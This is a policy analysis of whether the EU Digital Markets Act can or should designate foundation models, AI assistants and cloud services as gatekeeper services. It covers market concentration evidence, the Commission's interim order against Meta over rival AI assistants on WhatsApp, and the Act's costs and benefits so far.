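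Many companies use a foundation model without offering their customers a well-known assistant such as ChatGPT. For example, a developer might sell access to its model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. A bank could use the API to run a customer chatbot, and a publisher could use it to translate articles.

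The model supplier does not run a search engine. The bank's chatbot might be a virtual assistant if it gives access to other services, but then the bank would be its provider. The supplier does not run an online intermediation service either, because that category covers services that bring businesses and consumers together for transactions, and the supplier does not introduce anyone to the bank.

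Cloud computing is the closest category. The Act's definition covers digital services that give access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A hosted model arguably qualifies, because the supplier runs it on a large pool of computers and customers pay for as much use as they need.

Even then, the user thresholds would fit the supplier as badly as they fit AWS and Azure, because the bank's customers do not pay the supplier and the bank does not provide cloud services. But AWS and Azure at least belong to a category that legislators deliberately put on the Act's list.

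The gateway criterion is a bigger obstacle to designation. The bank's customers reach it through its own website and may not know which model answers their questions. The supplier can raise its price or withdraw the model, which could be costly for the bank, but it does not control the bank's access to its customers. ICLE objects to designating cloud services on the grounds that an essential input is not the same as a gateway. That objection is stronger here than for AWS, which also runs a marketplace.

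Downloadable models fit the Act's categories even less well. Once a company runs such a model on its own computers, the developer no longer provides a service that the Act could regulate and may not know how many people use the model.

A foundation model could still come under the DMA indirectly. If the Commission designates AWS, the resulting duties could affect how AWS offers other developers' models in its catalogue. Those duties would fall on Amazon, not on the models' developers.

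### Whether to add a category for generative AI

Yasar and colleagues (2023), in *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act*, made an early case for changing the law, arguing that the DMA might not adequately cover generative AI systems that could become gateways for other AI-based services. They proposed treating certain AI software as a core platform service and certain developers as gatekeepers, and checking whether the existing duties suit generative AI.

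In 2023 ChatGPT was only beginning to search the web and had no app from Booking.com. The existing definitions cover it better now, so the case for a new category to cover assistants is weaker than it was. The case for one to cover models sold only through an API is about as strong as before, since none of the ten types describes that business well.

A new category would also need its own rules for counting users and probably its own duties. The bank in the example would gain little from a ban on self-preferencing in rankings. It would care more about sudden price increases, losing access to a model it has built a product on, or the supplier using its data to launch a competing product. The existing duties clearly address only the last of these.

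AI and cloud computing were the most prominent topics in the consultation for the European Commission's review, which included a separate questionnaire on AI. Respondents called for the Act to cover both technologies more fully, and a "sizeable group" wanted the EU to revise it. The Commission nevertheless concluded that the Act was "fit for purpose". It will assess whether some AI services are virtual assistants and consider whether to use its existing powers to update any duties for AI. Its future priorities also include gaps in enforcement that could justify further designations.

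This order is reasonable because the Commission has never designated a virtual assistant and does not yet know how far that category extends. But it leaves foundation models without a clear place in the Act, since a delegated act cannot add a type of service.

The European Parliament takes a similar position. In its resolution, it asks the Commission to address AI and cloud services in time to prevent new forms of lock-in, including where gatekeepers use their control of data or computing power against new AI developers (paragraph 23). It also asks the Commission to assess closely whether cloud providers meet the criteria for designation, and to apply those criteria consistently across providers (paragraph 26). But it says the review should make full use of existing powers and avoid reopening the Act's "core objectives, scope or architecture" (paragraph 31).

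Parliament allows an exception where "demonstrated enforcement gaps or significant market developments" clearly justify it. If the Commission investigated a widely used assistant and found it was neither a search engine nor a virtual assistant, that would be a demonstrated gap. For foundation models, supporters of a new category would also have to show that suppliers are using their position to harm the businesses that depend on them.

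## Whether concentration in AI markets justifies designation

The Commission could fit cloud services and some AI assistants under the DMA, but whether it should is a separate question. Supporters of designation argue that AI markets are concentrated or soon will be, that the concentration will last, that competition law is too slow to deal with it, and that the DMA's duties would do more good than harm. Their case is much weaker if any of these claims is wrong.

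Concentration matters to designation mainly because it makes an entrenched position more likely. It is not itself one of the three criteria in Article 3, and a company with few rivals may still not be a gateway between businesses and consumers.

### How concentrated AI markets are

ICLE argues that there is no single AI market. The evidence does differ at each stage between making a chip and reaching a user:

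| Part of the market | Evidence of concentration | Evidence of competition | Coverage by the DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia supplies most specialised AI chips | Google and Amazon design their own | None |
| Computing power | Three US companies lead the European cloud market | New specialist providers | Cloud computing is on the list |
| Models | Few companies can afford to train the most capable ones | Several developers compete for the lead, and some models are free to download | No clear category |
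| Distribution to users | Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft can add assistants to products people already use | ChatGPT gained a huge EU audience without its own phone or operating system | Duties for named services, and possibly the virtual assistant category |

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable foundation models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training such a model is very expensive, but answering one more request costs little, so the supplier with the most customers can spread its training costs most widely. They expected strong competition among less capable models.

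The sums have since grown much larger. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of this pays for AI, but very few companies could match even the smallest of these budgets. All four are already gatekeepers for other services.

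So far, high costs have not produced a single leader in models. In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the record on a broad index of model capabilities from an OpenAI model. Just over a week later, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. Neither company is a gatekeeper, and neither began with a search engine, an operating system or a cloud business. *The Commission’s Seven Claims, Tested*, ICLE's critique of the Commission's review, adds that the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how efficient training and downloadable models can upset assumptions about the advantages of scale.

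This is good evidence against a monopoly in models, though a market with only a handful of competitors is still concentrated. It is weaker evidence against concentration in computing power, because a company that downloads a free model still needs chips to run it and may rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The argument from concentration is therefore stronger for cloud services than for foundation models. It is strongest for chips, which the DMA does not cover.

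### Whether the leaders can stay ahead

People tend to keep the software that comes with a device. The DMA made Apple and Google show users a screen for choosing a browser, and Mozilla says people have since picked its browser, Firefox, on these screens more than 6 million times. *If at First Consumers Don't Switch, Regulate Again* (Radic, 2026) cites Mozilla's estimate that Firefox has 113% more daily iOS users in the EU than it would have had without the law. If Mozilla is right, the old defaults had kept many people from a browser they were willing to use.

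Google's Gemini has a similar advantage on Android. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that giving rival assistants equivalent access to the phone could curb this advantage and strengthen incentives to innovate. The Commission's July decision on Android provides for much of this access without designating any new service.

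It is less clear how much of an advantage data gives. Google has offered rival search engines a dataset under the DMA, but the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published with the European Commission's review, reports "no meaningful uptake". ICLE criticises the Commission for forcing Google to share data without first showing that a lack of data keeps rivals out. But ICLE also cites rivals' estimates that only 1–2% of the dataset is useful, which would explain the low uptake just as well as rivals not needing more data. The fuller data that Google must share from January 2027 will be a better test.

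An assistant's memory could also keep users from leaving. Someone whose assistant knows their job, family and past requests may stay with it even if a competitor has a better model. EU privacy law already gives people a right to move personal data they have provided, and they can often copy an assistant's memory as text. However, few people seem to use such rights. By April 2026, about 40 outside companies had connected to the gatekeepers' data-transfer tools, but only thousands of people had used them, even though many of the services involved have more than 45 million EU users each.

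Some respondents to the Commission's AI consultation worried about developers' dependence on the big cloud companies. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. These cloud companies sell computing power to developers whose assistants compete with their own, so they could favour their own assistants through the prices or access they offer. But the partnerships are not exclusive. Anthropic uses chips from both Amazon and Google, and OpenAI, which once relied on Azure, now also buys computing power from Oracle and Amazon.

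Large platforms can also buy potential challengers. According to the European Parliament's resolution *Competition policy* (7 July 2026), the companies that the DMA covers have acquired nearly 700 smaller ones since 2000, but the Commission received notice of only about 19 of these deals. The vast majority of the acquisitions that gatekeepers reported under the DMA in 2025 concerned AI. OpenAI does not have to report its own acquisitions under the DMA unless the Commission designates it.

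The best reason to doubt that any lead will last is that people can easily use several assistants at once. A social network is hard to leave because a user's friends are on it, while a chatbot can be just as useful to someone whose friends all use another one. ICLE sees no evidence that AI markets are prone to tipping. This could change as assistants add outside apps, because a large audience attracts developers, whose apps attract more users. The European Commission already sees network effects and strong economies of scale in several parts of the AI industry.

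For now, the evidence of a lasting advantage is stronger for assistants built into phones and messaging apps than for standalone chatbots. Gatekeepers own most of the operating systems and messaging apps involved, and the Commission has already designated many of these services under the DMA.

### What the WhatsApp case shows about speed

The Commission opened competition proceedings over Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. An AI case that took as long could span several generations of models.

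Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp tests whether competition law can move faster. Before October 2025, companies such as OpenAI could offer their assistants through the software that connects businesses to WhatsApp. Meta then changed its terms:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta introduces a ban on rival general-purpose assistants |
| December 2025 | The Commission opens a competition investigation |
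| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes full effect, leaving only Meta AI on WhatsApp |
| February 2026 | The Commission takes the preliminary view that it may need to act before a final decision |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta lets rivals return for a fee |
| April 2026 | The Commission says it intends to order Meta to restore access |
| May 2026 | Meta offers one month of free access |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access within five working days |

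The order is an interim measure, which the Commission can impose while it investigates. The Commission found that Meta was "at first sight" abusing a dominant position, and that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Ribera (2026), the EU's competition chief, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the market could tip before the investigation ended. The order lasts until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first.

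Meta said it would appeal the order, which it called "regulatory overreach". It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, subsidised by European businesses (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission has since published the full decision, which rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The main investigation has no legal deadline.

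The order came almost eight months after Meta introduced the policy and less than five months after the ban took full effect. The DMA has not been clearly faster. If the Commission designates AWS and Azure in December, the duties will apply about 19 months after those investigations opened. The Commission opened a DMA investigation in March 2024 into whether Google favours its own services in search results, and had still not finished it by April 2026.

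The WhatsApp case is still weak evidence that competition law is generally fast enough. The Commission has used these interim powers only twice, first against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. To use them, it must show an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The remedy was also unusually simple, because Meta only had to go back to its earlier terms. The Android decision requires Google to open features that rivals have never been able to use fully, and an interim order to do that would be hard to justify as a temporary return to earlier conditions.

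The case also shows a limit of designation. WhatsApp was already a named service under the DMA, but the law did not clearly prohibit Meta's ban. Neither the interoperability duty for messaging nor the duty of fair access clearly covers a company that wants to offer its AI assistant to WhatsApp's users. If the Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI could also exclude rivals in ways that the DMA's fixed list of duties does not cover.

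In its July resolution, the European Parliament asks the Commission to use the two laws together. It wants appropriate use of interim measures in fast-moving digital markets and binding time limits for competition investigations. It also supports a new power to fix structural market problems that existing competition rules cannot.

### Benefits and costs of the DMA so far

BEUC, an umbrella group for European consumer organisations, says the DMA already gives people more choice, for example by letting them message WhatsApp users from another app. BEUC (2026) wants the Commission to enforce the law more firmly and to address AI and cloud services. The Commission's own evidence shows some real changes, but mostly on a small scale:

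| Area | Reported result | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Browser choice | New users up 250% at Aloha and 164% on iOS at Opera | The companies' own figures, and large percentages can come from small numbers |
| Consent to combine personal data | More than 45% of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% in some cases | Shows that people use the choice, but not that rivals gain from it |
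| Alternative app stores | The share of users who give up while installing one developer's store fell from 65% to 25% | One developer's figure, with no evidence on prices or quality |
| Access to device features | Apple received 102 requests in about eight months of 2025 and has released solutions for 22 | Alphabet had released none in response to requests |
| Messaging | Two new apps connect to WhatsApp | Both are small and launched only in November 2025 |

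ICLE objects that these figures count new options instead of lower prices or better products, and that the Commission never shows what would have happened without the law. This is a fair criticism of most of the table. Mozilla's estimate for Firefox does account for what would have happened without the law, though Mozilla benefits from the rule. Radic also accuses the DMA's supporters of inconsistency for treating users' choices as proof of success when users pick Firefox, but not when fewer than 1% of Meta's users pay for a version without ads.

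Some of the DMA's costs fall on businesses it is supposed to help. Trade associations told the Commission that small hotels reported losing 20–30% of their web traffic or direct sales, and some retailers lost 40–50% of their unpaid search traffic, after Google changed its search results to comply with the ban on self-preferencing. ICLE cites research by Pablo Delgado that found a 30% fall in direct bookings through Google's hotel advertisements. Intermediaries benefited most, including Booking.com, which is itself a gatekeeper. Similar rules for an AI assistant could help large comparison sites more than the hotels and shops listed on them.

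Consumers can lose convenience too. Google had to remove its built-in maps from search results, and ICLE cites a 2025 study by Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi that found searches for mapping services rose 21% afterwards. Traffic to competing map services did not rise by a comparable amount, so many people seem to have taken an extra step to reach Google Maps. Carmelo Cennamo and colleagues estimate the DMA's total cost to EU service businesses at up to €114 billion in lost revenue.

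Gatekeepers told the Commission that providing interoperability is expensive and creates security and privacy risks, while other respondents said small companies spend heavily on trying to use their new rights under the DMA. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) argues that giving outside AI services deep access to Android conflicts with EU rules on cybersecurity and data protection. The certification rules in the final Android decision partly address this objection.

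For AI, the most visible drawback is delayed releases. ICLE lists Apple Intelligence, live translation on AirPods, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and some of Meta's AI features among products that reached the EU late. AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024 and in the EU about ten months later, in late March 2025.

The DMA did not cause every delay. Apple cited its interoperability duties under the DMA when it held back Apple Intelligence in 2024. But Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot, then called Bard, in 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns, before any of the DMA's main duties applied. Companies that oppose a law also have a reason to blame it for their own decisions. Even so, if designation delayed a widely used assistant by several months, millions of people would have to wait for a useful tool, and the gain in competition would be uncertain.

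### The risk of acting too soon or too late

*The DMA's AI Dilemma*, a post on ICLE's blog Truth on the Market, describes a trade-off between competition law and rules like the DMA. The DMA is meant to be faster, but its categories and duties assume people use digital services in certain ways, while competition law's general standards can adapt to new products.

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for under €150, and it books one without showing any alternatives. Even if the ban on self-preferencing applied, it would be hard to check whether the agent chose that hotel for the user's benefit or its provider's. Rules designed for today's chatbots might miss this problem. But if the Commission waits until such agents are common, one may already handle so many bookings that hotels depend on it.

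Respondents to the Commission's AI consultation were divided over when to act. Many wanted strict enforcement of the current rules, and a large number wanted to extend them. A smaller group, including gatekeepers, urged caution because they saw strong competition among services that were still new. Some respondents to the wider review also wanted to shorten the three-year period in the user thresholds so the law could reach fast-growing AI services sooner.

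In its July resolution, Parliament asks the Commission to assess in the next review whether the list of core platform services should better reflect AI models, chatbots and virtual assistants. That review is due in 2029, a long wait in this industry. Parliament also wants the Commission to update the duties for cloud services, using its current investigation to remove barriers to switching. But it warns against an "unnecessary expansion of obligations".

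Designating a company unnecessarily and acting too late can both be hard to correct. The Commission can withdraw an unnecessary designation, but it took about 19 months to do so for Facebook Marketplace. If it acts too late, rivals may have gone out of business, and a later order is unlikely to bring them back. This favours early action when a simple measure can preserve access that rivals already have, as on WhatsApp. It is a weaker argument for imposing a full set of duties on a new product whose role is still changing.

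### Pressure from the United States

The companies most likely to face designation for cloud or AI services are American, and the Trump administration has repeatedly called on the Commission to spare US technology companies. In 2025, the US Trade Representative listed EU digital rules among foreign trade barriers. That December, it threatened to retaliate against European service companies and named several possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral.

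In early 2026, press reports suggested that the Commission was ready to slow some investigations or reduce fines to avoid upsetting Washington. Ribera denied this and told members of the European Parliament not to believe rumours, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act*. Several members still complained of slow procedures and too few staff. In July, Parliament warned against foreign interference and urged the Commission to enforce the DMA regardless of political pressure.

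The threat of retaliation could influence when the Commission acts and how large its fines are, but it does not affect whether a service meets the criteria for designation. US companies also do not all have the same interests. Ribera said half of the complainants in the WhatsApp case were American AI companies.
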